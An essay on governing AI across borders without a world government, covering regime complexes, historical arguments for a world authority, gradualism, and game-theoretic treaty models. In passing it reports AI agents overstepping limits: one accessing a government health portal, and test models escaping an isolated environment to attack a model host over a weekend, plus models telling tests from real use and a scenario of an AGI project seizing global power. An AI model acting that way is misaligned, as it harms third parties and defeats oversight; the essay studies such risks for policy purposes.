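# Global governance of AI without world government: what partial institutions can achieve

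## What world government, global governance and gradualism mean for AI

Global governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of rules, institutions and habits of cooperation through which states, companies and other bodies try to manage AI across borders, without a government above the states. It includes treaties, codes of conduct, technical standards, scientific panels and regular meetings of officials. Much of the recent effort concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few companies in a few countries build these systems, but people almost everywhere can use them or be harmed when they fail.

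Some people hold that only an authority with power over every state and every developer could control the risks of advanced AI. Gradualists answer that states and companies should build partial arrangements now, such as an agreement among a few countries, a rule for one sector, or a voluntary code. Both sides start from the observation that national law reaches only part of the problem.

### Why the risks cross borders

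A national regulator has power over the people and companies on its territory, but users can reach an AI model over the internet from another continent. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can download them. Nobody can then recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

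Misuse is the simplest case. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second country to find a weakness in the software of a hospital in a third. According to the same report, criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

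AI accidents also cross borders. In June 2026 an agent belonging to the US company OpenAI got into a data portal of Medicare, the Australian government's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that the agent was carrying out a health research task at the time, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files.

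Loss of human control is a more serious failure, and experts define it differently. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines it as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The usual example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of an isolated environment, reached the open internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). People stopped the attack, so it does not meet the stricter definition, but the agents had kept it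 going over a weekend by moving between online services. The UN panel warns that a local failure of this kind could spread across national borders.

A race between developers can do harm even if no one breaks a rule. If one company holds back a model for two months of safety tests, a rival abroad can use those months to win its customers. Governments face the same pressure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that France, Germany and Italy had misgivings about strict European rules for general-purpose models because they feared the rules would hurt innovation, and that Chinese policymakers relaxed some of their own rules for a similar reason. Companies can also move, and Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, expects them to seek out more permissive jurisdictions. The movement of risky activity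 from places that a rule covers to places that it does not is called leakage.

### From world government to soft law

World government means a single political authority with the power to make and enforce law over all states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes the medieval poet Dante's argument that two equal rulers will come into conflict, so a third with wider jurisdiction must stand over both. Such a government would deal with war, trade and crime as well as AI.

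A comprehensive authority could set and enforce binding AI rules on every state and developer without having to govern anything else. In 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed a body for the most powerful systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA inspects only states that have agreed to inspection, so a faithful copy would not be a comprehensive authority. Most proposals are more modest. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals under seven models, including scientific panels, joint research and emergency response. Only one of the seven models is meant to enforce standards or restrictions.

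A comprehensive authority might in practice come to resemble a world government. It would need inspectors, sanctions and perhaps force to close a data centre against the will of a large state, and those powers are much of what people hope for or fear in a world government.

A binding treaty needs far less than a world government does. It creates legal obligations only among the states that join. Members write these obligations into national law, which their own courts and regulators apply, and the members monitor each other. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals need a sovereign to keep the peace among them, but he did not think that states needed one in the same way. In 1651 he wrote that leagues of states with no human power above them were lawful and "profitable for the time they last".

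Koenig-Archibugi (2019), in *Global governance*, describes how modern states manage ozone depletion, the spread of financial crises and bans on certain weapons without a world government. Their institutions help them do this without issuing commands, by sharing information about members' past behaviour, defining what counts as cheating, improving monitoring and coordinating the penalties that members impose themselves.

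A treaty on AI already exists, so the argument that states can make one without a world government does not depend on analogy. Governments began signing the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, though this does not show whether the convention changes anyone's conduct. The European Union has gone further among its own members with the AI Act, a binding law backed by fines, which rests on institutions that those states created by treaty.

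Soft law, the weakest form, consists of declarations, codes and standards that guide conduct without being legally binding. Examples include the recommendation on AI ethics that the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021, and the code of conduct for developers that the G7 group of wealthy democracies released in 2023. Chesterman describes the international response to AI as overwhelmingly non-binding. But as the Institute for Law & AI points out, informal norms can carry some force while negotiations over a stronger institution are slow or have failed.

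### Many institutions and no hierarchy

All these forms short of world government belong to global governance. The Commission on Global Governance, in *Our Global Neighborhood* (1995), used the term for all the ways in which people and institutions, public and private, "manage their common affairs", and added that this did not imply world government. A partial arrangement is an agreement or institution that is limited in its members, subject, sector or legal force. When several partial arrangements cover the same subject, political scientists call them a regime complex.

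The concept comes from Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, who define it as an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing one issue. Their case was the ownership of plant genes. For most of history seeds and cuttings were free for anyone to take. During the twentieth century seed and drug companies sought patents on what they had developed, and states rich in wild plants claimed those plants as sovereign property. The international rules grew up in five places:

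- a 1961 convention on the rights of plant breeders
- the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization
- a network of crop research centres with large seed collections
- the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property
- the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity

Different groups of states and ministries ran these negotiations on different timetables, and nobody had settled which rule should apply when two conflicted. Diplomats often chose wording broad enough to hide the conflict and left the details to be worked out in practice.

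AI governance has taken a similar shape. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) calls "regime complex" the standard description of the field, and cites a 2025 analysis that coded more than a hundred institutions. The analysis found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour.

The Carnegie Endowment sees advantages in this. Separate bodies can work on science, access and military uses at the same time, membership can vary by subject, and work can start without a treaty, which takes years to negotiate and ratify. But this looseness also leads to gaps and duplicated effort because nobody is in charge, and it lets a government that dislikes one body's rules move to another body or found a new one. Raustiala and Victor call this forum shopping.

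### What gradualists claim

Gradualism says that partial arrangements should be built now, before any comprehensive authority exists. The case for it rests on three claims that evidence can test:

1. A comprehensive authority will not arrive soon.
2. Partial arrangements lower risk in the meantime.
3. Partial arrangements do not block stronger ones later.

The claim about timing has some direct support. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the search for a single institution faded less than a year after the 2023 proposals. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, writes that UN members at a 2024 summit did not want anything ambitious and lacked the money for it. Rivalry between the United States and China adds to the doubt. But Chesterman also argues that major changes in world institutions follow crises, as the League of Nations followed the First World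 War and the United Nations the Second, so an AI disaster could overturn a forecast based on the present mood. "Soon" is also ambiguous, since ten years is quick for a treaty organisation but a very long time in AI.

It is harder to show that partial arrangements lower risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes several institutions including an international agency and an agreement on chips, recommends "incremental, sensible steps" that build on what governments already do. Even sensible steps can leave the danger unchanged, because members may promise only what they would have done anyway, members may break their promises, or the risky work may move to places outside the agreement. Supporters have to show that harm is less likely with the arrangement than without it.

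The remaining claim concerns displacement, the harm done when a weak measure delays or replaces a stronger one. Gradualists can point to human rights law, where, as Chesterman notes, states deliberately began with wide participation and shallow obligations. They can also point to plant genetics, where a voluntary undertaking of 1983 preceded a full treaty in the same organisation, though by roughly two decades. A possible reply draws on Raustiala and Victor, who expect path dependence in a regime complex, meaning that existing rules constrain and channel new ones. A weak reporting rule could then serve as the draft for a strict one, or as a government's reason for saying that it has already dealt with the matter.

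It is possible to accept some of these claims and reject others. A critic may accept that no AI authority is coming soon and that voluntary codes do some good, and still reject gradualism because the codes give governments an excuse to stop there. But this objection would fail if stronger arrangements could never be achieved, because the codes would have nothing to displace.

### Four ways to measure an arrangement

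Four measures help to test the claims: who takes part, how deep the obligations go, whether members keep them, and whether risk falls.

Participation is the easiest to count. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred states were party to none. But counting members can mislead, because a few firms in a few jurisdictions hold most of the computing power, cloud services and model development behind frontier AI. An agreement that covered those firms would matter more than one that had 150 members but left them out.

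The depth of an agreement is how much it makes its members act differently than they would have without it. Depth can vary within a single document, such as the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, states committed to making their digital legislation compatible with international law, but they only called on technology companies to respect human rights, which left companies free to change nothing.

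Verification means having others check whether members keep their obligations. A good record of compliance means little on its own, because a promise to carry on as before is easy to keep. Compliance can also be hard to establish. The *International AI Safety Report* counted twelve companies that published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Anyone can confirm that these documents exist, but an outsider needs access to the company to find out whether staff follow them.

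The purpose of governing AI is to reduce risk, but this is also the hardest effect to observe. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year and that a treaty cuts this to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 82% without the treaty and 90% with it. Because a decade without a catastrophe is likely either way, it would be weak evidence that the treaty had worked. AI also changes in the meantime. Risk can rise under a useful rule because models have become more capable, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule.

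Smaller incidents might serve as a substitute, as near-misses do in aviation, but records of them are sparse. Australia waited months to learn of the Medicare breach, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. According to Booth, OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face, because the relevant laws in California and New York apply only when an incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Those countries are not a representative sample, but the gap is wide. Better reporting would also create a problem, because the number of known incidents would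 rise even if the danger were falling.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on pre-release tests fail to predict how a system behaves in real use, and notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Governments therefore face what it calls an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed. The UN panel also warned in July that clear evidence may come only after the chance to use it has passed, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

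The case for or against gradualism therefore rests largely on indirect evidence. Political theorists argue over how much authority the problem requires, and game theorists work out when states would keep an agreement that nobody can enforce. Historians have studied how earlier dangerous technologies came under international rules. Researchers have compared large numbers of treaties and surveyed opinion. Regulators, UN bodies, coalitions and the great powers have a short record on AI itself, and outside reviewers have begun to check whether companies kept their promises. Researchers have also used scenarios to examine whether institutions that grow step by step can keep up with the technology.

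## Political arguments for a world authority and against waiting for one

The case for a world authority is much older than AI. Applied to AI, it has four steps:

1. Some dangers from AI cross borders, and no state can remove them alone.
2. States with no authority above them will race each other instead of holding back together.
3. Only an authority above the states can stop the race.
4. The danger is grave enough to justify the risks of creating one.

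Gradualists rarely deny that the dangers cross borders, and many agree that states tend to race each other. But they doubt that only a world authority can help, or that it would be safe. Some accept the whole argument for an authority and still object to waiting for one, because showing that the world needs it does not create it.

### Hobbes's argument, with states in place of people

Hobbes argued for a sovereign because people with no ruler fear each other. The international version of his argument replaces people with states. Hobbes did not extend it this way himself, but Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, derives the extension from his premises. Sætra reads Hobbes as judging a political body by how well it serves individuals. If separate states leave individuals exposed to war and climate change, a world government could serve them better.

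*The case for global governance of AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2024) applies Hobbes's argument to AI. Left to themselves, nations would compete without regard to safety, and some would benefit while others suffered. A global authority could solve this problem by restraining them. But Coeckelbergh adds that the case for global governance does not depend on this argument. The European Union, the United States and China had all begun to make their own rules, so a world without an authority may be less bleak than Hobbes's state of nature. It would still be unfair, because "islands of regulation" protect only the people who live on them. Justice therefore requires a global framework even if no race takes place.

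Critics say that such a framework would be undemocratic, unrealistic, insensitive to cultural differences and bad for innovation. Coeckelbergh answers each charge, replying to the charge of unrealism that states already accept global rules for aviation and nuclear technology. But those rules depend on the consent of states, and a gradualist could accept nearly all of Coeckelbergh's argument.

The Hobbesian argument is weakest where it compares states to people. Hobbes thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by plotting if not by force, so nobody could feel safe without a ruler. States are fewer and harder to destroy, and they can watch each other and retaliate. AI might narrow this difference. If a small group with a downloaded model could do mass harm, the weak could threaten the strong, as Hobbes described.

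### Einstein and Russell after Hiroshima

The atomic bomb made world government a serious political cause for a few years. In 1945, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, Albert Einstein wrote that "as long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, war is inevitable". He wanted the United States to give the secret of the bomb to a world government, not to the United Nations or the Soviet Union. In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) complained that nobody had made the world safer from war since the first bomb. In a passage that The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) reprints, he also admitted that civil war was one risk of a world government, because no member would be free to leave. But he thought that a world government was certain to come in time, either by agreement or through the victor of another world war.

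Einstein, the best-known advocate of world government, also argued for gradual steps towards it. If the Soviet Union refused to join after every effort to persuade it, he wanted the other nations to form a "partial world Government" rather than wait. Open Culture's *When Albert Einstein Championed the Creation of a One World Government (1945)* (2017) reports that this government was to cover at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas and stay open to new members. By 1950 he was asking for less. In *Arms Can Bring No Security* (1950), he argued that even a declaration by the nations that they would work together towards a "restricted world government" would considerably reduce the danger of war, because peaceful cooperation depends first on trust and only second on courts and police.

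According to Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell once reasoned that nuclear weapons had made global government immediately necessary, that the Soviet Union would never agree to it, and that the only way to get it was therefore to wage war on the Soviet Union. Anyone who thinks a world authority is indispensable for AI has to say what should happen if the United States or China refuses to join. In 1955 Russell and Einstein signed a far milder appeal. Its resolution, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, asked governments only to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully.

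The world has avoided a third world war without a world government, which counts against Einstein's claim that war was "inevitable" without one. Craig answers that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to a nuclear exchange over Cuba, and that deterrence has to work for as long as states keep the weapons. Eighty years without such a war cannot show that deterrence will keep working, but they do show that a confident prediction that anarchy among states will soon lead to catastrophe can be wrong by decades. That matters to anyone deciding how much to sacrifice for a world authority now.

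### Bostrom's singleton and the vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the argument in more general terms in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over major features of its territory, including taxation. A world government, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all be singletons. Each could solve coordination problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races or a single group's use of a decisive technological lead against everyone else.

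Bostrom's list of possible singletons also includes a moral code that spreads because people who follow it treat each other better than they treat outsiders. If others can monitor compliance, joining may be in everyone's interest. Such a code has no ruler, so the example weakens the inference from "the world must coordinate" to "the world must have a government". But the code would need to be universal and fairly strict, which no existing AI code is.

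His later vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, the world cannot reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and a very large number of people have widely varying motives.

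In an example quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Deterrence between governments would then be little help, because any angry individual could destroy a city. In a passage quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, he concludes that general protection against such discoveries would require closing the gaps in both policing and global governance.

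Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance depends on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which he treats as an open question. In a line quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he says the hypothesis gives a reason for these measures roughly in proportion to the probability that it is true. That reason must still outweigh their drawbacks. His argument also concerns protection against every possible discovery, while a particular danger may have a narrower remedy. Frontier AI still depends on large amounts of computing power that few organizations control, so governments could watch its developers without watching everybody. A dangerous model whose weights anyone can download would be closer to Bostrom's example of a weapon made with glass and a battery.

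### An authority that nobody voted for

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a world authority might emerge by accident, whereas all the arguments above assume that states would have to create one on purpose. The paper, a research note that its publisher labels as closer to work in progress, is about the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities in every area.

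Whoever runs that project must decide whose instructions the AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then helps to build much more capable systems very quickly, the project could gain a lead that nobody else can counter. It might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm its rivals and stop anyone else from building similar systems. The project would then determine what happened to the world, and would give up that power only if it chose to.

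The scenario depends on how fast, how long and how concentrated such a burst of progress would be, and Forethought does not know any of these. A private company would be the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government could take it over. Other countries might restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. They would find it harder to restrain a consortium of governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain.

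Forethought nevertheless prefers the consortium, because several governments with a real share of control could resist if one of them turned authoritarian. Its weakly held recommendations are that:

- a coalition of democracies should run the project, under an interim agreement with a fixed end date
- each member should have a fixed and weighted vote, since a country might otherwise multiply its digital citizens to win control
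- countries outside should receive large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty

The argument for leaving most countries out is partly that the United States would be unlikely to accept a global democracy. It also rests on a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Forethought adds that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, and that including all of humanity adds only about one more. This will not reassure the billions of people left out, and Forethought expects that some governments might steal the model or attack the project to avoid being ruled by it.

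If the scenario is even moderately likely, waiting is risky. A company or a single government may become a world authority while states put off every partial arrangement until they can agree on a proper one. But gradualists also have reason to worry, because a club of states that pools its AI development is a partial arrangement and, according to Forethought, the kind of project that outsiders would find hardest to stop.

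### Why Mitrany and Niebuhr would not wait

In the 1940s, people were already arguing about whether to wait for a world authority. Fagley (1946), in *World Government vs. World Community*, writes that the peace movement was united behind the United Nations until Hiroshima split it. One side still saw the UN's cooperative machinery as the "attainable next step", while the other now demanded a world government.

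The political scientist David Mitrany proposed in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that states stop arguing over a world constitution and set up agencies for particular jobs, such as running railways, shipping or aviation across borders. Each agency would have only the members and powers its job required. States would never have to give up sovereignty all at once, and as the agencies multiplied, their members would have more to lose from fighting each other. This view became known as functionalism. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948), Mitrany complained that reformers in times of transition would rather fight over a theory than work together on a problem.

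Functionalism works best where every state wants the same result, such as preventing aircraft collisions. It is less convincing where one state's gain is another's loss. AI governance includes both kinds of problem, with accident reporting in the first group and limits on military systems in the second. The European Union shows the method's reach and its limits. Craig credits it with binding former enemies together without the violence of creating a single European state, but notes that its members kept control of defence, so it could not stop Britain from joining the war in Iraq.

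The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr opposed world government on different grounds. Niebuhr (1942) distinguished idealists, who wanted a single global government after the war, from realists, who doubted that anyone could create one. He published "The Myth of World Government" in 1946 and "The Illusion of World Government" in 1949. According to Lovin, in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, Niebuhr rejected the idea that a social contract creates a community. He argued that human communities had a long "organic cohesion" before anyone wrote them a constitution, and that the world as a whole had no such cohesion. He also noted that much of the enthusiasm for world government was openly anti-Russian, and he called instead for acts that were "more difficult, though more immediate and modest".

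Modest steps could fail too. In 1946 Niebuhr suggested, among other steps, handing knowledge of the bomb to a world judicial body, and the American plan for international control of atomic energy failed that same year. He also became less sure of his position. Around 1960, Craig writes, Niebuhr and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau both concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, though neither could say how to get one. The two positions are compatible, since something can be necessary and still unattainable. But anyone who holds both must accept that partial steps may be the best available policy and still be inadequate.

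### The danger of global tyranny

Immanuel Kant wanted a confederation of states and rejected a world state because it might become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Under a world government, there would be no other states to defeat a tyrant, take in people who fled or help those who stayed. Bostrom makes the same point about a bad singleton, in which "all the eggs are in one basket", and adds that surveillance and other security technology might make it permanent.

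Craig replies that Kant lived when war could not kill everyone, so the alternative to a world state was less dangerous than it is today. He adds that governments often use foreign threats to justify conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent, an excuse that a world government would not have. The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes this second point in his case for a small, federal world republic. More recently, Koenig-Archibugi argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that a single world government may be more plausible and desirable than its reputation for tyranny suggests.

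The reply about foreign threats is only partly convincing, because governments have often found enemies at home. An AI authority would also have more means of repression than Kant could have imagined, particularly if it alone could run the most capable systems. None of this justifies the status quo, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most liberal opponents of world government want international institutions with enough authority to change what states may do.

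### The gradualist papers on AI

The AI papers repeat much of this, but they can draw on existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment's case for a regime complex draws on climate change and global health, where many overlapping bodies already share the work. It also cites cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has produced extreme fragmentation there. To avoid that outcome, states would have to negotiate shared principles from the start, which requires some of the agreement they lacked when they settled for a looser system.

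Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) explain in *Global AI governance* why they expect a central body to fail. States see AI as a source of economic and military advantage, so they trust each other less on AI than on most subjects. International institutions are also struggling with more members, harder problems and overlapping mandates. A central AI agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to the work of private companies, and its mandate could soon be out of date. Roberts and colleagues would rather have existing bodies align their targets, share information and agree on how to settle conflicts, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, provides expertise for now.

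They acknowledge that these bodies are weak. Fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO to apply its policy tools. All members of the G20 group of large economies endorse fairness in AI, but the European Union takes this to mean banning some uses of facial recognition, while China permits technology that recognises ethnicity.

On feasibility, they also argue in their paper that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks that make nuclear material controllable, but that the capacity to develop it is so concentrated that an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. If so, a fairly strong arrangement would need few members, and the obstacle would be rivalry among those three rather than the nature of the technology.

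Roberts and colleagues take their main lesson from climate policy. Governments spent decades seeking a central agreement, failed at Copenhagen in 2009, and only then turned to a looser system that also relied on cities and companies. "We should not make the same mistake with AI", they conclude. But the failure to reach a central agreement does not show that the looser system works. Chesterman treats climate as a warning, since action remains difficult even though the scientific consensus is fairly clear and the crisis moves slowly. AI moves fast, and scientists have no such consensus about it.

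In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further and call consolidation "premature and ill-suited". They want governance to resemble the internet, with many centres and many links, so that work can continue elsewhere when one forum stalls. Some efforts will duplicate others, which they regard as a source of natural experiments. They take the internet, which has no central governing body, as evidence that self-organised governance can last, but concede that engineers had to add security and privacy later.

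Redundancy helps when the task is to spread information or keep a service running. It helps much less when a developer refuses to take part, because adding forums makes no difference if the developer ignores them all. Kerry and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that limits on military AI depend on an agreement between the United States and China, and that no broader consensus is possible without one.

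The fullest statement of the gradualist view is Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Maas rejects what he calls "epistemic and political pessimism", the belief that AI is too uncertain or too unstoppable for anyone to make useful decisions now. He presents tools for working out which changes deserve regulators' attention, when to act, and how overlapping institutions can learn from each other, but no single blueprint. He also draws on David Collingridge's 1980 version of the evidence dilemma, in which delay brings knowledge but makes correction harder.

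### Whether governance can replace government

Weiss (2014), in *Is 'Good-Enough' Global Governance Good Enough?*, calls global governance a "second- or third-best surrogate" for authority and enforcement. He makes the displacement argument in its general form, saying that a growing number of institutions can give the impression of progress and distract from problems they have no power to solve, such as the spread of advanced weapons. But his remedy is stronger intergovernmental organisations, above all a rebuilt United Nations, and his strategy includes the continued growth of existing practical cooperation. He objects to being satisfied with partial arrangements, so a gradualist who wants them to grow need not disagree.

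Craig's account also includes a more fundamental objection from the political theorist Alexander Wendt. Wendt writes that the key problem for any system of governance is "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers". However many useful agencies the world has, a great power can still go to war, and agencies that fail to stop it lose their authority too. The equivalent for AI is a great power that decides to build a system everyone else has agreed to avoid. Partial arrangements would then fail when they mattered most, though they might still have prevented many smaller harms. Not every supporter of radical change accepts that a sovereign is the only answer. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig contrasts believers in an authoritative world state with Deudney, who would rely on mutual restraint, an internal balance of power and strong arms control institutions.

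Chesterman criticizes Maas for writing as though there were someone to carry out his advice. The word "we" occurs more than 400 times in Maas's book, as in "it is important that we get AI governance right". Chesterman replies that explaining why "we" need global governance does not explain why those who hold power would create it. States and AI companies hold different kinds of power, and neither may have much reason to use it for a common end. Even states use their power inconsistently. The United States has shown that it can restrict other countries' access to advanced chips. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended its controls to the weights of some advanced models, but the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

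This objection weakens the case for a world authority at least as much as the case for gradualism, since the same reluctant powers would have to create a far stronger institution. It does rule out gradualist proposals that list desirable reforms without saying who would carry them out. Chesterman's own priorities are fairly modest. He wants red lines against AI that nobody could control or contain, and enough transparency to trace what a system does back to a person, a company or a state.

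### How much delay gradualism can afford

Weiss's worry about distraction raises a question of quantity, because a partial step might reduce the risk now and also postpone the authority that would end it. The following example is illustrative, and none of its numbers is a forecast. Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe runs at a constant yearly rate until a world authority arrives in T years and ends it. Partial steps cut that rate by a fraction f but delay the authority by d years. Without them, the world faces the full rate for T years. With them, it faces a rate of 1 − f times the original for T + d years. The partial steps pay if

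(1 − f)(T + d) < T, which means d < fT/(1 − f).

The yearly rate cancels out, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on the break-even point. If the authority is 20 years away, steps that cut the risk by 20% are worth a delay of up to 5 years. Steps that cut it by 5% are worth a delay of only about 1 year, so a weak code could do net harm if it gave governments an excuse to put off negotiations for slightly more than a year.

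Changing the assumptions moves these figures a good deal:

| Assumption | Longest delay worth accepting if steps cut risk by 20% | Longest delay worth accepting if steps cut risk by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, authority certain to come in 20 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Risk starts at zero and rises steadily | 2.4 years | 0.5 years |
| 50% chance that the authority never comes, counting risk over 50 years | 17.5 years | 3.7 years |
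| Authority brings dangers of its own, equal to 30% of the original yearly risk | 8 years | 1.5 years |

Delaying the authority does more harm if risk is rising, because the extra years without it come when AI is most dangerous. Delay matters less if the authority may never come, since partial steps may then be the only protection. But partial steps could also make an authority less likely. Over the same 50 years, with no delay, steps that cut risk by 5% stop being worthwhile if they lower the chance of an authority from 50% to below about 44%. Steps that cut risk by 20% remain worthwhile until that chance falls to about 21%.

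The calculation also assumes that partial steps can only delay the authority. According to Weiss, earlier generations of scholars saw each new international organisation as a step towards authority over the whole world. If they were right, d is negative and any cut in risk is pure gain. The result also changes if the authority would itself be harmful. If its dangers are at least as great as the risk that remains under the partial steps, no delay, however long, is a reason to reject those steps.

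## Mathematical models of cooperation without an enforcer

The Hobbesian argument depends on the prediction that states with no authority above them will fail to exercise joint restraint. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make that prediction precise. Since the 1990s, economists have used it to calculate how many countries would keep to a pollution treaty that no court or police force could enforce. Their results are mostly discouraging, but they depend on conditions that treaty designers can partly change.

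### A treaty among ten countries

An agreement is self-enforcing if each member prefers to keep it even though nobody can force it to. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) presents two models of such agreements, and in both the agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) contains a version simple enough to work through by hand.

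Suppose ten countries can each take a precaution against AI accidents. A country that takes it loses 10, and every country, including that one, gains 3. (The numbers are invented, but the method is Barrett's.) A country that acts alone has a net loss of 7. If all ten act, each gains 30 and loses 10, for a net gain of 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma because, whatever the others do, each country is better off by 7 if it doesn't act. If they all reason this way, none takes the precaution and they all get nothing.

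Barrett assumes that countries that sign a treaty choose together what is best for them as a group, while each country outside it chooses what is best for itself.

| Countries taking the precaution | Each of them gains | Each of the others gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

Suppose that acting costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. Three members would each lose 1 by acting, so they do nothing. Four members would each gain 2, so they act. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop acting and the country that left gets 0 instead of 2, so nobody leaves. A fifth country would get 5 by joining but gets 12 by staying out, so nobody joins. Larger treaties fall apart for the same reason. A member of a treaty of five, for example, gains by leaving because the other four carry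 on without it. The stable coalition therefore has four members, the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit (10/3).

The ten countries together gain 80 out of a possible 200. Each of the six outsiders gains six times as much as each member, so every country would prefer to be an outsider.

Barrett argues that nobody would believe a harsher threat, such as a treaty in which all ten countries agree to stop cooperating for good if any one of them leaves. Standard results in game theory show that a threat like this can hold any number of countries together if they deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future. But after one country had left, the other nine would still gain 17 each by continuing to cooperate, and since diplomats can meet and renegotiate, they would continue.

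Barrett also found that states cooperate least where cooperation would do the most good. If the precaution cost 28 instead of 10, all ten countries would join, because nine would not gain by continuing without the tenth, but each country would gain only 2. If it cost 4, each country would gain 26 from full cooperation, but the stable treaty would have only two members.

Later work has softened these results somewhat. According to the review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), stable coalitions in the early models typically had two or three members, and most of those models assumed that all countries are alike. Larger coalitions could hold in models where countries differ, but only by including countries that contribute little. In other models membership changes over time, and for some parameter values every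 country eventually joins. Grabisch and colleagues find that a cost for leaving can also enlarge the stable coalition.

A coalition of four is a poor result for climate change, because nearly every country emits, but it might be a good one for frontier AI, which a few countries host. However, the model treats the ten countries as interchangeable, so it cannot be used to predict whether the four that join would be the ones that host frontier AI.

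### Penalties for staying out

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a way to form larger coalitions. A club is a limited group of states that gives its members benefits outsiders do not get. In his version, members would adopt a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a ton, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus found that without penalties the only stable coalitions do very little, but that a fairly low tariff was enough to bring high participation as long as the carbon price was no more than $50 a ton.

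In the ten-country example, a country that leaves the full treaty saves 10 but loses the 3 it was providing for itself, so its net payoff rises from 20 to 27. A penalty of 7 on outsiders cancels that gain, so all ten countries stay in if the penalty is at least 7.

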